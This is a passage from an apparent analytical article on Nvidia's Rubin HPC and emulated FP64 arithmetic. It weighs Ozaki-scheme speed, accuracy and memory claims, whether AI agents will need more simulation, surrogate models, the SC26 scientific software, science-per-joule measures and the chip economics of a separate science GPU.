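A newer version, Ozaki-II, needs fewer multiplications because it uses remainders instead of slices. Take 23 × 41. The software divides both numbers by 9, 10 and 11 and keeps only the remainders:

| Divide by | Remainder of 23 | Remainder of 41 | Remainder of their product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| 10 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 11 | 1 | 8 | 8 |

The correct product, 943, is the only number below 990 (9 × 10 × 11) that leaves remainders of 7, 3 and 8 when divided by 9, 10 and 11. The Chinese remainder theorem guarantees that there is only one. This method took three small multiplications, whereas splitting the numbers into single digits would have taken four.

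The advantage grows with precision because Ozaki-II needs one matrix multiplication per divisor. Świrydowicz and colleagues found that FP64 accuracy requires 15 or 16 divisors with INT8. With 16 divisors, the B200's INT8 speed would allow at most 281 teraflops of emulated FP64, about seven times the chip's native FP64 speed. Real programs would run below that limit because preparing the remainders and rebuilding the answers also takes time.

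These methods depend on whichever small number formats AI chips support. Nvidia cut INT8 speed sharply on the B300, so *Double-Precision Matrix Multiplication Emulation via Ozaki-II Scheme with FP8 Quantization* (Uchino and Ozaki, 2026) adapts the method to FP8, an 8-bit format that AI developers use more than INT8. *DGEMM with Ozaki Scheme I/II on FP4 Tensor Cores* (2026) makes it work in FP4. Doubling the values FP4 can store gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 and 12, and their negatives. Adding multiples of 13 to these gives all the missing integers; 5, for example, is 13 − 8.

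### The 200-teraflop claim

Nvidia lists 200 teraflops of emulated FP64 matrix multiplication for each Rubin. On 13 November, three days before announcing Rubin HPC, Nvidia (2026) published results for its new Ozaki-II software, which reached up to 175 teraflops on Rubin (5.5 times the native speed) and 147 on the GB200 (3.9 times). Rubin's native matrix speed is therefore about 32 teraflops, so its tensor cores don't seem to double native FP64 speed the way the H100's did.

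Rubin also has a new number format for emulation, so Nvidia evidently designed part of the chip with this use in mind. According to ServerNews' *NVIDIA ускорила эмуляцию FP64-вычислений на своих ИИ-чипах* (2026), the format is called TI16 and holds 12-bit whole numbers from −2,047 to 2,047. If the slicing rule carries over to 12 bits, five slices would be enough instead of seven, and the original Ozaki scheme would need 15 multiplications instead of 28.

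Speedups like these depend as much on how slow the native hardware is as on the software. On the RTX PRO 6000, a workstation and server GPU with very little native FP64, emulation was 10 to 23 times as fast as native arithmetic but reached only 37 teraflops. In *FP64 Is All You Want, INT8 Is All You Need*, Hoefler (2026) searched for the combinations of divisors that need the fewest multiplications and got up to 83 times native speed on the B300. That would be roughly 100 teraflops, less than Nvidia's result for the GB200.

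Whole programs gain less from emulation than their matrix multiplications. Nvidia tested a quantum chemistry method called CCSD, which calculates how the electrons in a molecule affect one another. With emulation, the complete calculation ran twice as fast on Rubin and 1.4 times as fast on the GB200. If every matrix multiplication on Rubin ran 5.5 times as fast, they must have taken up about 60% of the original running time, and the rest ran no faster. When Nvidia also let some steps use lower precision, the complete calculation ran five times as fast on Rubin as it had originally.

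In an earlier test, Nvidia sped up Quantum Espresso, a widely used materials program, by a factor of 1.5. It reports a 6.6-fold speedup on Rubin for BerkeleyGW, another materials program, but this is relative to native matrix multiplication, and Nvidia doesn't say the speedup applies to the whole program.

### How many programs can use it?

AMD criticised the approach at SC26, where it was promoting its MI430X, a GPU with up to 288 teraflops of FP64 in hardware. AMD said that the Ozaki scheme suits less than 10% of HPC workloads and triples memory use (Kampman, 2026, *AMD touts the advantages of native FP64 for HPC*). Both figures are in the study by Świrydowicz and colleagues.

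The 10% figure is based on a small sample of eleven applications and benchmarks that AMD's engineers examined. Multiplying dense matrices was the dominant work in only one of them, Linpack, the TOP500 benchmark. One in eleven is 9%, which is probably where "less than 10%" comes from. The sample includes heat conduction, fluid flow, particle transport and the movement of atoms, but no quantum chemistry and none of the materials programs that Nvidia uses to demonstrate emulation. The figure also counts every program equally, regardless of how much computer time laboratories spend on each.

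AMD gave a different estimate ten months earlier. In January 2026 The Register interviewed Nicholas Malaya, an AMD fellow and later an author of the study. According to TechBriefly (2026), he said that 60% to 70% of HPC workloads would gain little or nothing, which could leave 30% or more with something to gain.

Nvidia's examples are just as selective, since it picked programs that spend much of their time on matrix multiplication. The share of computing time spent this way will differ between laboratories. It could be large at a chemistry centre and close to zero at one that mostly simulates airflow. But AMD's basic point holds, because the heat-flow step contains no dense matrix multiplication, and neither do most stencils, reductions or sparse solvers. Rubin's relevant speed for these is 33 teraflops rather than 200.

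Matsuoka, who directs the RIKEN Center for Computational Science in Japan, thinks emulation could handle much of the work in these programs too. He argues that GPUs could run most of the common simulation routines as small matrix multiplications, doing the conversion on the chip while they wait for data from memory anyway. In his model, Rubin's theoretical limit for emulated FP64 is 473 teraflops, and large matrix multiplications could reach about 235.

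Those are calculations, not measurements, and they are sensitive to their inputs. Matsuoka's early versions used an FP8 speed for Rubin that was too low by a factor of 4.4. He also isn't neutral, because RIKEN is developing its next supercomputer with Nvidia.

Even he would leave some work to the native FP64 circuits for now. Splitting the inputs for emulation takes time, and with today's methods that time outweighs the benefit when a program uses each number only once or twice, as in multiplying a sparse matrix by a vector. He also found that emulating a three-dimensional Fourier transform, which turns a field into a set of waves, would take 63 to 87 milliseconds on a B300 for a grid of 1,024 points along each side. If memory bandwidth were the only limit, it would take about 13 milliseconds.

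Programmers can sometimes avoid the problem by changing the method. Lockwood notes in *Ozaki scheme* that Nvidia has developed an alternative method for fluid simulations that rely on Fourier transforms, so that these simulations can use emulation too. But this requires rewriting the program, which many laboratories hoped to avoid.

### Small matrices and memory

Matrix size also matters. Świrydowicz and colleagues tested GEMMul8, RIKEN's open-source version of Ozaki-II, on three GPUs. These are some of their results in teraflops, using 16 divisors in INT8 for the B200 and MI355X, and 12 in FP8 for the B300:

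| GPU | Method | 1,024 × 1,024 | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16,384 × 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | Native | 27 | 35 | 36 |
| B200 | Emulated | 8 | 74 | 131 |
| B300 | Native | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| B300 | Emulated | 4.6 | 31 | 64 |
| MI355X | Native | 38 | 66 | 69 |
| MI355X | Emulated | 7 | 66 | 124 |

Emulation made the B200 more than three times slower on matrices of 1,024 by 1,024. Doubling a square matrix's width requires eight times as much multiplication but only four times as much conversion, so the conversion overhead matters less as matrices grow. Awkward sizes can also slow emulation more than native arithmetic. On AMD's GPU, increasing the width from 4,096 to 4,097 cut emulated speed by more than 25% and native speed by less than 5%.

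One result in the table counts against AMD's case. AMD's MI355X has strong native FP64, but it multiplied the largest matrices in the table 1.8 times as fast with emulation.

AMD's claim about memory is accurate for a single multiplication. Two 40,960 by 40,960 matrices and their product take up 37.5 gigabytes. Ozaki-II needs another 64 to 83 gigabytes for the remainders, which brings the total to between 2.6 and 3.1 times the original. Lockwood considers this a serious drawback because many simulations already fill the GPU's memory.

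Ernst replied in January that the overhead applies only to the matrix multiplication, not to the whole application, and that the matrices are typically a few gigabytes in size. AMD's measurements partly support him. For matrices of 16,384 by 16,384, the multiplication needed 13 gigabytes of extra space, less than 5% of Rubin's memory, and its speed was already close to the maximum. A program could split a larger matrix into blocks of that size and reuse the same space for each. But a simulation that fills all 288 gigabytes would have to shrink to free up those 13 gigabytes.

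Better software can reduce the problem. *EmuGEMM* (2026) combines the steps of emulation so that more intermediate results stay on the chip, which also cuts memory traffic.

### Are the answers accurate?

According to Dataconomy, Ernst told The Register that emulation is at least as accurate as FP64 tensor core hardware. Malaya doubted that good benchmark results would carry over to real physical simulations.

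AMD's tests support Ernst in ordinary cases. Świrydowicz and colleagues multiplied matrices that ranged from very well behaved to so sensitive that tiny input changes can ruin later calculations. With enough divisors, emulated and native results agreed closely in every case. The emulated results were also bit-for-bit identical on all three GPUs. The native results differed because each GPU adds the products in a different order and so rounds differently.

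Inputs that mix very large and very small numbers can break the Ozaki scheme. Suppose a row contains 1,000,000 and 0.000001, and the matching column contains 0.000001 and 1,000,000. Each pair multiplies to 1, so the correct answer is 2, which native FP64 gives. The Ozaki scheme first puts each row and column on a common scale. If it keeps eight digits, counting from the largest entry, 0.000001 becomes zero in both places and the answer comes out as 0.

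AMD's version of this test used random matrices of 1,024 by 1,024 and multiplied or divided their entries by ever larger powers of two, in a way that shouldn't change the product. The emulated results gradually lost accuracy and were visibly wrong once the factors reached about 2 to the power of 34, or 17 billion. A program could run into this problem if it stored, say, pressures in pascals and lengths in metres in the same row.

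AMD's test used a fixed number of divisors, but Nvidia's library checks the range of the inputs, chooses the precision to match, and returns to native FP64 if emulation wouldn't be worthwhile. *Guaranteed DGEMM Accuracy While Using Reduced Precision Tensor Cores* (2025) describes the method. With these checks, badly scaled data should make a program slower, not less accurate. AMD didn't test Nvidia's library, so its results don't contradict this.

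Emulating double precision could reduce speed significantly. Researchers at Argonne, an American national laboratory, are measuring how the slowdown depends on the data. The laboratory's *Evaluating FP64 and FP32 Emulation* cites speedups of up to 13.2 times for Nvidia's library, but warns of "hidden" overheads with some inputs. Argonne's findings will be useful because it doesn't sell chips.

Malaya's other objection was that the Ozaki scheme doesn't fully follow IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic. The standard specifies how to round each operation and handle special values, such as infinity, negative zero and "not a number", which a computer produces when it divides zero by zero. Programmers use these values to detect errors. Infinity can't be cut into slices, so a simple version of the scheme could return an ordinary-looking but wrong number instead of a special value.

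Nvidia's software again checks the inputs for special values. Bayraktar (2025), presenting the software for Nvidia, said that it switches to native hardware when necessary to handle them, and that users would have to turn emulation on themselves in the first release. Following the standard doesn't guarantee identical rounding in matrix multiplication, because the standard doesn't fix the order in which a computer adds up the thousands of products. This is why AMD's native results differed between GPUs.

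### An estimate for Rubin HPC

Rubin's 33 teraflops equal about 1.15 gigaflops per CUDA core, although separate circuits do the FP64 arithmetic. At the same rate, a chip with 50,000 cores would reach about 58 teraflops.

From the P100 to the B200, Nvidia's main data-centre GPUs did FP64 at half their FP32 speed. Half of Rubin HPC's estimated 227 teraflops in FP32 is about 113. The table also shows the results at a lower clock rate, 1.8 gigahertz:

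| FP64 speed compared with FP32 | At 2.27 GHz | At 1.8 GHz |
|---|---|---|
| About a quarter, as on Rubin | 58 teraflops | 46 teraflops |
| Half, as on the H100 and B200 | 113 teraflops | 90 teraflops |
| About a sixtieth, as on the B300 | 4 teraflops | 3 teraflops |

Nvidia has confirmed none of these. The bottom row would make little sense for a GPU aimed at science. Nvidia's claim of three times Blackwell's performance is weak evidence for half speed over quarter speed. A chip with three times the B200's FP32 performance would also have three times its native FP64 performance if FP64 ran at half the speed of FP32, but only about one and a half times if it ran at a quarter.

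For memory-bound programs, the choice hardly matters. If Rubin HPC has 33 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, the heat-flow step could run at no more than 18.6 teraflops. The step can use at most 64% of a GPU's peak, so it would need a peak of about 29 teraflops to reach that speed, and even a peak of 46 teraflops would be more than enough.

FP64 throughput matters more for programs that do a few more operations on each number, such as the 50 or so routines in AMD's study that would be limited by it on Rubin. With 58 FP64 teraflops and 33 terabytes per second, Rubin HPC would have about the same ratio of compute to memory bandwidth as Rubin, so the same routines would be limited by FP64. They would still run about 1.7 times as fast as on Rubin, because the whole chip would be bigger. With 113 teraflops, some would become memory-bound again and the rest would run about 3.4 times as fast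 as on Rubin.

Speed on dense matrices depends heavily on the tensor cores. If Nvidia keeps four in each SM and they run as fast as Rubin's, emulation could reach about 350 teraflops. If it removes half of them to make room for more CUDA cores, that falls to about 175, no faster than Rubin today. If it removes them all, a 58-teraflop chip would multiply FP64 matrices more slowly than an H100 from 2022.

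## Will AI agents need much more simulation, as Nvidia says?

AI agents will probably run many more simulations than people do now, mainly because they can take over the slow work of setting them up. Research may speed up by much less, because a laboratory test often takes far longer than the simulations that lead to it.

An AI agent is a program, usually based on a language model, that plans a task, runs other software and uses the results to decide what to do next. "Agentic HPC" is Nvidia's phrase for supercomputing in which agents choose simulations, launch them and read the results. Ian Buck's version of the case for Rubin HPC is short: "For agents tackling science and engineering, faster simulation means faster discovery." Combined with the fuller account in TechSpot, the argument runs like this:

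1. Agents will propose far more candidate materials, molecules and designs than people could.
2. Each candidate has to pass a simulation before anyone pays for an experiment or a prototype.
3. Simulation will therefore be what holds research up.
4. Faster simulation will therefore lead to faster discovery, and laboratories will want more chips for it.

### Plans for agents at Los Alamos

Nvidia was already making a similar case in June 2026 at ISC, a supercomputing conference in Hamburg, where it said it had designed the Vera Rubin platform for "the era of agents". It also said that Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory that does a lot of open research too, had chosen Vera Rubin hardware for three new supercomputers. HPE will build all three.

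Mission will be used for national security work. Vision is for open research, and its planned uses include agents, large AI models for science, and simulations of materials, nuclear energy, fusion and quantum computing. Veritas, which Nvidia announced at ISC, is the most closely tied to agents. It will have Rubin GPUs and separate sections with only Vera CPUs, and Nvidia says its purpose is to let agents advance research at the laboratory.

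The CPU sections make sense because agents spend much of their time on ordinary computing, such as reading files, writing input data and starting programs. At SC26, Nvidia (2026) announced racks of Vera CPUs, which it is also marketing for simulation and "agentic science". Even if agents create a lot of new demand, some of it will be for CPUs.

In 2025, Los Alamos researchers also published their own set of agents, URSA, which can run physics simulation codes. In its June announcement, Nvidia did not estimate how many simulations agents will run on the new machines.

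### What agents change

Ordinary software can already list billions of candidate molecules by combining known chemical building blocks, more than any laboratory could simulate. Agents add the labour needed to turn each idea into a working simulation, which means choosing the cells and time steps, writing the input files, fixing errors and reading the output.

Suppose this takes an engineer eight hours for a simulation that runs for one hour. Tripling the simulation's speed cuts the total from nine hours to eight hours and 20 minutes, which makes the work only 8% faster. If an agent can do the engineer's part in five minutes, the total falls to 65 minutes, and the simulation accounts for 60 of them. Tripling its speed then makes the work 2.6 times as fast. This makes Nvidia's claim that simulation will become the bottleneck plausible, even if agents never have better ideas than people.

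Nvidia's hardware may also increase simulation's share of the total time. Nvidia rates its four-GPU Vera Rubin node at up to four times the performance of Hopper for simulation, and up to eight times for running AI models. If both speedups were fully achieved, the agent's five minutes would fall to about 38 seconds and the simulation's 60 minutes to 15, raising simulation's share from 92% to 96%.

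### How well do agents run simulations?

Several research groups have tested agents on this work. Foam-Agent, published in 2025, takes a plain-English description of a fluid-flow problem and writes the input files for OpenFOAM, a widely used simulation program. It then runs the program, reads any error messages and corrects the files. It succeeded on 88% of 110 tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model. An earlier agent, MetaOpenFOAM, succeeded on 55.5% of them.

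El Agente Q, also from 2025, does quantum chemistry. Its developers gave it six university course exercises, and it completed more than 87% of the work on average, often by finding and fixing its own mistakes. Today's models are much better than the ones in these tests, so success rates should now be higher.

Unlike course exercises, though, research problems don't have known answers. A simulation can run perfectly and still be wrong, for instance because its cells are too large to show a small hot spot. An agent that doesn't notice may base its next 50 simulations on a false result, which would increase demand for computing without producing useful research.

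*Nvidia ускоряет научные открытия* (Darth Sahara, 2026) describes how researchers at the company Pacific Fusion use Nvidia's new software when they simulate the plasma (very hot, electrically charged gas) in fusion targets and reactor chambers. The software lets them see what the plasma is doing before a run ends, and they can connect an agent that reads these early results and helps adjust the simulation. Darth Sahara gives no figures for how well this works.

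An agent of this kind could even reduce the need for computing. If half the runs go wrong and the agent stops each of those a quarter of the way through, the same set of runs takes 37.5% less computer time.

It is less clear that agents will search widely on their own. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, 2026) tested six recent models on tasks from the research group's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. An agent that behaved this way in a materials laboratory might simulate only a few candidates before reporting the best one.

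Epoch AI's tasks were not physical simulations. A programmer can also get around the problem by writing a loop that makes the agent try 100 candidates, but then the laboratory decides how many simulations to pay for, as it does now.

### Does every candidate need a simulation?

Whether AI agents will need much more simulation depends on how practical physical testing is. Aircraft makers rely heavily on simulation because they don't build an airliner just to test a new wing shape, and Los Alamos does because the United States hasn't tested a nuclear weapon since 1992. Nvidia's claim is close to true in those fields.

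In much of chemistry and biology, tests can be cheap and simulations unreliable. Drug companies use robots to test hundreds of thousands of compounds on proteins or cells, often without simulating any of them first. Lila Sciences, an American company, adapted one of Nvidia's language models to design recipes for quantum dots, tiny crystals whose colour depends on their size. The adapted model was 61% accurate, better than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Nemotron for Science* (2026). Nearly two in five of its answers were wrong, so someone has to check them, and the obvious way to check a recipe is to make the dots rather than simulate them.

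AI models can also do the checking. Nvidia's *Connecting Energy Use to Scientific Output with Science per Joule* (2026) includes tests of the neural networks OpenFold3, which predicts protein shapes, and RFD4-Proteina, which designs new proteins. A researcher can design a protein with RFD4-Proteina, check its likely shape with OpenFold3 and order a sample without running a conventional simulation.

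### Surrogate models

A surrogate model is a neural network trained on the results of full simulations to imitate them. It can estimate the answer for a new input in a fraction of the time, often accurately enough to identify which candidates are worth studying further.

Surrogates could greatly reduce the demand for simulation. Suppose a laboratory has a million candidate materials, of which 1,000 are good, and a full simulation of each takes one GPU-hour. Simulating them all would take a million GPU-hours. The laboratory could instead use 10,000 GPU-hours of simulation to produce training data for a surrogate, then screen the million with it. If the surrogate passes all the good materials and 1% of the bad ones, about 11,000 get through. About nine in ten of those are bad, so the laboratory runs the full simulation on all of them. The simulations take about 21,000 GPU-hours in total, 98%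 less than simulating every candidate.

But few laboratories would have spent a million hours without the surrogate. If this one could previously justify 5,000 simulations, chosen by hand, the surrogate has quadrupled the number of full simulations the laboratory runs by making a much larger search worthwhile.

In Google DeepMind's GNoME project, published in 2023, a neural network picked out crystal structures that looked stable, and researchers checked them with density functional theory. They then retrained the network on the results and repeated the process. The share of its picks that passed the check rose from under 6% to over 80%, and the project found 2.2 million new structures that were stable according to the calculations. Researchers would not have run that many calculations without the network to choose the structures.

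Weather models show the possible energy savings. STRATA, a model from Nvidia's researchers and their co-authors, imitates global simulations detailed enough to show individual storms. It simulates about 48 days of weather per megawatt-hour, more than 50 times as many as the conventional model SCREAM, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s STRATA Reaches About 48 Simulated Days per Megawatt-Hour* (2026).

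The comparison counts only the energy used to run the finished model. A laboratory that trained a surrogate like this on one simulated year from the conventional model would have to simulate slightly more than a year of weather with it before saving any energy, even without counting the energy used for training. STRATA's longer forecasts also develop large-scale biases and growing errors, so it can't simply replace SCREAM for studying the climate.

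Agents could make such errors worse. An agent told to find the strongest material will look for the one the surrogate predicts is strongest, but that prediction may be wrong if the material is unlike anything in the training data. The more candidates an agent tries, the more of these mistakes it will run into, and full simulations are one way to catch them.

How much AI agents need Rubin HPC depends largely on how their work divides between surrogate models and conventional simulations. Today's Rubin, with its many tensor cores, already suits surrogates. Nvidia is designing Rubin HPC for conventional simulations, which provide the surrogates' training data and the final checks.

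### A research loop in numbers

Suppose an agent is looking for a better battery material. It proposes a candidate, simulates it and uses the result to choose the next one. Each round takes five minutes of the agent's time and 60 minutes of simulation, and the agent does 100 rounds, one after another. A laboratory then makes the best candidate and tests it for a week.

| Simulation speed | 100 rounds | Including the laboratory test |
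|---|---|---|
| As now | 4.5 days | 11.5 days |
| 1.7 times as fast | 2.8 days | 9.8 days |
| 3 times as fast | 1.7 days | 8.7 days |
| Instant | 8 hours | 7.3 days |

Tripling the simulation speed makes the 100 rounds 2.6 times as fast, but the whole project only 1.3 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast chip would make the project 1.6 times as fast. A memory-bound program would run roughly 1.7 times as fast on Rubin HPC as on today's Rubin if the memory bandwidth per core stayed the same. That speedup would make the whole project about 1.2 times as fast.

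If the agent needs a laboratory result after every ten rounds, the project includes ten weeks of tests, and tripling the simulation speed shortens the project by only 4%.

A real project had similar proportions. In 2024 Microsoft and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory reported a search for a new battery electrolyte, the material that carries charge between a battery's two ends. They started with 32 million candidates, used AI models to discard most of them and simulated the more promising ones. The computing that narrowed the list to 18 took about 80 hours, a little over 1% of the almost nine months it took to reach a working prototype.

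However, faster simulation can improve the result without shortening the wait. An agent's 100 rounds now take 4.5 days. With simulations three times as fast, it could do 260 rounds in that time. If one candidate in 100 is good, the chance of finding at least one good candidate would rise from 63% to 93%. A laboratory could also use the extra speed to run more accurate simulations. If the better accuracy raised the success rate of tests from one in five to one in two, the average wait for a success would fall from five weeks of tests to two, which saves far more time than any change in the table.

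Laboratory work is getting faster as well. In 2023 the team behind A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, reported that the lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days, or about seven hours per target. If a test in the battery project took seven hours instead of a week, tripling the simulation speed would make the project 2.4 times as fast. But outside chemists re-examined A-Lab's results in 2024 and concluded that it hadn't discovered any new materials. They found errors in the automated analysis of the samples, and they found that the predictions had ignored disorder, the way atoms of different elements can swap places in a crystal. Faster simulations wouldn't have fixed the predictions if they still assumed perfectly ordered crystals.

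Nvidia is also working on the laboratory step. Nvidia's *Enabling Real-Time AI for Scientific Instruments with GPU-Native Data Acquisition* (2026) argues that AI could guide a running experiment if the measurements reached the AI quickly enough. According to Darth Sahara, Nvidia's DAQIRI software sends data from an electron microscope at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory straight to GPUs, so that scientists can choose the next measurement before the experiment ends.

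All of this assumes the rounds have to happen in sequence. If the 100 candidates don't depend on one another, a laboratory with 100 of today's GPUs can simulate them all in about an hour. The important measure is then how many simulations a budget buys, and Nvidia hasn't given a price for Rubin HPC.

### The software released at SC26

Nvidia released a collection of scientific software at the conference, much of it as additions to CUDA-X, its set of ready-made GPU libraries. Darth Sahara lists these tools and speedups:

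| Software | What it does | Reported speedup |
|---|---|---|
| cuPhoton.xBeam | Combines signals from radio telescopes | More than a month cut to 8 minutes |
| cuPhoton.xLens | Analyses plasma simulations as they run | None given |
| cuPotential | Speeds up simulations of molecules | Up to 3 times |
| Daviator | Speeds up VASP, a program for simulating materials | Up to 22 times |
| cuSpa | Calculates cell outlines in images of tissue | 900 times, compared with CPUs |
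| rapids-singlecell | Analyses data on individual cells | 200 times, for one company |
| HMMER for GPUs | Works out what proteins do from their sequences | Up to 84 times |

Only cuPotential and Daviator speed up simulations themselves. Deutscher describes xLens as a library for simulating plasma, but Darth Sahara says it analyses simulations that other software runs. Most of the other tools analyse data from telescopes, microscopes and gene sequencers, which has little to do with agents that need to simulate more candidates.

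Daviator is the most relevant to Nvidia's argument because it also speeds up small calculations that used to run faster on CPUs, and researchers need millions of calculations like these to train surrogates. Nvidia says it cuts costs by up to 75%. If that figure and the 22-fold speedup describe the same calculation, the faster hardware costs 5.5 times as much per hour, and a laboratory with a fixed budget could run only four times as many calculations.

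Nvidia followed this on 1 December with cuPlasma, software for fusion research. It cut the running time of a simulation with more than 2.2 billion cells from four months to just over four days, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia introduces fusion simulation software in US energy work* (2026). That is nearly 30 times faster, but the comparison is between 60 Rubin GPUs and 60 CPU-based systems. A laboratory that still runs its simulations on CPUs could therefore gain far more by moving to today's GPUs than one already using Rubin is likely to gain from Rubin HPC.

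Nvidia also introduced Nemotron for Science, a package for building research agents. It includes an open model, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, and instructions for adapting a language model to a field of science. The open model has 124 billion parameters, about a tenth of which are active at any time. Nvidia (2026) says the package also includes LitmusBench v0.2, a set of nearly 50,000 chemistry questions for training and testing models. Many are about properties such as how well a molecule dissolves or how the body processes it. A model that learned to answer these reliably could rule out some candidate molecules before anyone simulated them. Argonne National Laboratory and the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany are building the Nemotron model into their own agents.

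### A month's work in eight minutes?

Nvidia's best-known claim from the release, which Deutscher reports, is that xBeam can cut the time for data analysis at the Event Horizon Telescope from a month to eight minutes. The telescope is a network of radio observatories that takes pictures of black holes.

The task is called correlation. The network has 13 stations, each recording radio waves at up to 64 gigabits per second. The software lines up the recordings, correcting for the signal reaching each station at a different time. It then splits them into frequencies and multiplies the results for each of the 78 pairs of stations.

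In a technical post, Nvidia (2026) reports a test in which xBeam, running on 64 Rubin GPUs, correlated 10 terabytes of data in 70 seconds, compared with 8.89 hours for a CPU baseline. That is about 460 times as fast, but cutting a 30-day month to eight minutes would require a 5,400-fold speedup.

The two figures may refer to different amounts of data. The telescope collects petabytes, and processing one petabyte at the baseline's speed would take 37 days, which fits "more than a month". The 64 GPUs would need almost two hours to process the same petabyte. To finish in eight minutes, Nvidia would need about 930 GPUs, or 13 of its 72-GPU racks, and the software would have to scale perfectly. If this guess is right, the claim is possible but compares a large supercomputer with a much smaller CPU system.

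The test also covers only correlation. Astronomers still have to calibrate the results and reconstruct an image, which xBeam doesn't do. The first picture of a black hole came out in April 2019, two years after the observations. The hard drives from the South Pole alone took more than half a year to arrive, because planes couldn't collect them during the Antarctic winter.

### Science per joule

If agents do multiply the number of simulations, electricity may limit a supercomputer centre before chip speed does. In November Nvidia proposed that centres measure "science per joule", the scientific output divided by the energy used to produce it. For simulations of molecules, the unit of output is the atom-timestep, which is one atom moved forward by one step, so a million atoms simulated for 1,000 steps count as a billion atom-timesteps. For climate models, the unit is the simulated day.

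Nvidia didn't invent the idea of measuring science per unit of energy. Its post cites an earlier energy measure for climate models, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) in the US has described a study that uses a similar "science-per-energy" measure.

Nvidia compared a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs with servers that use the older H100:

| Program | GPUs (Blackwell and H100) | Speed | Output per joule |
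|---|---|---|---|
| LAMMPS, for molecules and materials | 72 and 72 | 1.29 to 1.41 times | 9% to 17% more |
| ICON, for weather and climate | 72 and 120 | About the same | About 20% more |

The speeds for LAMMPS come from ServerNews' *Наукоёмкость в джоулях* (2026). Speed rose more than efficiency, so the Blackwell rack must have drawn more power, by somewhere between 10% and 30%. ICON needed fewer Blackwell GPUs partly because each has more than twice as much memory. ICON also spent 26% less time waiting for data from the edges of neighbouring regions. Nvidia's calculation included the power used by the NVLink switches, which was about 7% of the rack's total.

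These are small gains for a new generation of GPUs. If agents led a centre to run ten times as many simulations and output per joule rose by 20%, the centre would still need more than eight times as much energy. Nvidia hasn't disclosed Rubin HPC's power use, so nobody outside the company can yet estimate whether the chip will do better.

Software can save as much energy as new hardware. In the study that ORNL describes, mixing high- and low-precision arithmetic cut energy use by 6% to 25% for a materials program and by up to 45% for an astrophysics program on Nvidia GPUs. The AMD hardware in the study showed no such benefit.

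Nvidia's simulation results cover only the main computing phase and exclude setup, reading and writing files, and the energy for cooling the building. A fair count of the energy used in an agent's research loop would also include the energy that the language model uses to choose each simulation and read the results.

The measure also doesn't account for the quality of the output. STRATA scores more than 50 times as high as SCREAM, even though STRATA's errors grow in longer forecasts. An agent that simulated one useless molecule 1,000 times would score the same as one that simulated 1,000 different molecules and found a new drug.

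## Why make a separate chip for science?

AI companies and laboratories now want different things from a GPU, and AI brings in so much money that Nvidia has little reason to compromise its main chip for science. It is less clear whether sales to laboratories alone would pay for a second chip, which may be why Nvidia is also pitching Rubin HPC to companies that analyse commercial data.

### One GPU for both jobs

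Shortly before the P100, Nvidia had separate chips for simulation and for training neural networks. The K80 board of 2014, mainly for simulation, used a variant of the Kepler design with twice the registers and shared memory in each SM. The M40 of 2015, for training neural networks, ran FP64 at 1/32 of its FP32 speed.

The P100 of 2016 suited both scientific simulation and neural networks. It ran FP64 at half its FP32 speed for scientists and 16-bit arithmetic at twice its FP32 speed for neural networks. Both uses benefited from its high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Nvidia's data-centre business had revenue of only about $830 million that fiscal year, so a second large GPU would have been a heavy expense.

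Laboratories soon used the same chips for both simulation and AI. The Summit supercomputer at Oak Ridge, which topped the TOP500 in 2018, had more than 27,000 V100s. That year, researchers from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and Nvidia used Summit's tensor cores to train a neural network that finds storms in the output of climate simulations. With the A100, Nvidia made the tensor cores multiply FP64 matrices as well.

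The balance between the two kinds of arithmetic held until the H100. This is how many 16-bit operations each GPU can do in the time it takes to do one in FP64, using Nvidia's peak speeds for dense matrices:

| GPU | Year | 16-bit operations per native FP64 operation |
|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 4 |
| V100 | 2017 | 16 |
| A100 | 2020 | 16 |
| H100 | 2022 | 15 |
| B200 | 2024 | 56 |
| B300 | 2025 | about 1,800 |
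| Rubin | 2026 | 121 |

Nvidia cut FP64 circuits most heavily in the B300. It put many of them back for Rubin, which suggests that it still wanted its main GPU to work for laboratories. But Nvidia now designs the rest of the chip mainly for AI. Its engineers explain Rubin's features by how they speed up "agentic inference", the running of language models behind AI agents. In 2025, The Next Platform described Nvidia's approach as making AI GPUs "that can do some HPC", and AMD's as the reverse.

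### What FP64 costs in silicon

Rubin's dies are at the maximum size, so any area Nvidia gives to one kind of circuit has to come from another. FP64 circuits are especially large, because a multiplier's area grows roughly with the square of the number of digits. By that rule, an FP64 multiplier (53 binary digits) would take up as much space as 23 of the 16-bit kind (11 digits) or about 700 of the FP4 kind (two digits). The real ratios are smaller, because each multiplier also needs adders and wiring that don't shrink as quickly.

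Nvidia doesn't publish how it divides up a die, but suppose, for illustration, that tensor cores take up 25% of the area and FP64 circuits 10%. An AI company would give up all the FP64 circuits for 40% more tensor cores. A laboratory that simulates airflow might prefer to halve the tensor cores, which would free enough space to more than double the FP64 circuits. The laboratory could also use that space for general cores or a larger cache. Cache is becoming more expensive relative to other circuits, because its memory cells have barely shrunk in TSMC's recent processes while other circuits have kept shrinking.

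On a shared chip, AI customers pay for FP64 circuits they don't use. If these circuits took up 5% of each die and Nvidia could earn 5% more by using the space for AI, it would gain $5.4 billion a quarter, based on its latest quarterly data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion. This estimate is surely too high, since the revenue includes networking and other equipment, but even a tenth of it would be more than $500 million. A separate chip for science could therefore pay for itself even if it sold poorly, as long as it let Nvidia remove FP64 circuits from its AI GPUs without losing laboratories as customers.

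### How large is the market?

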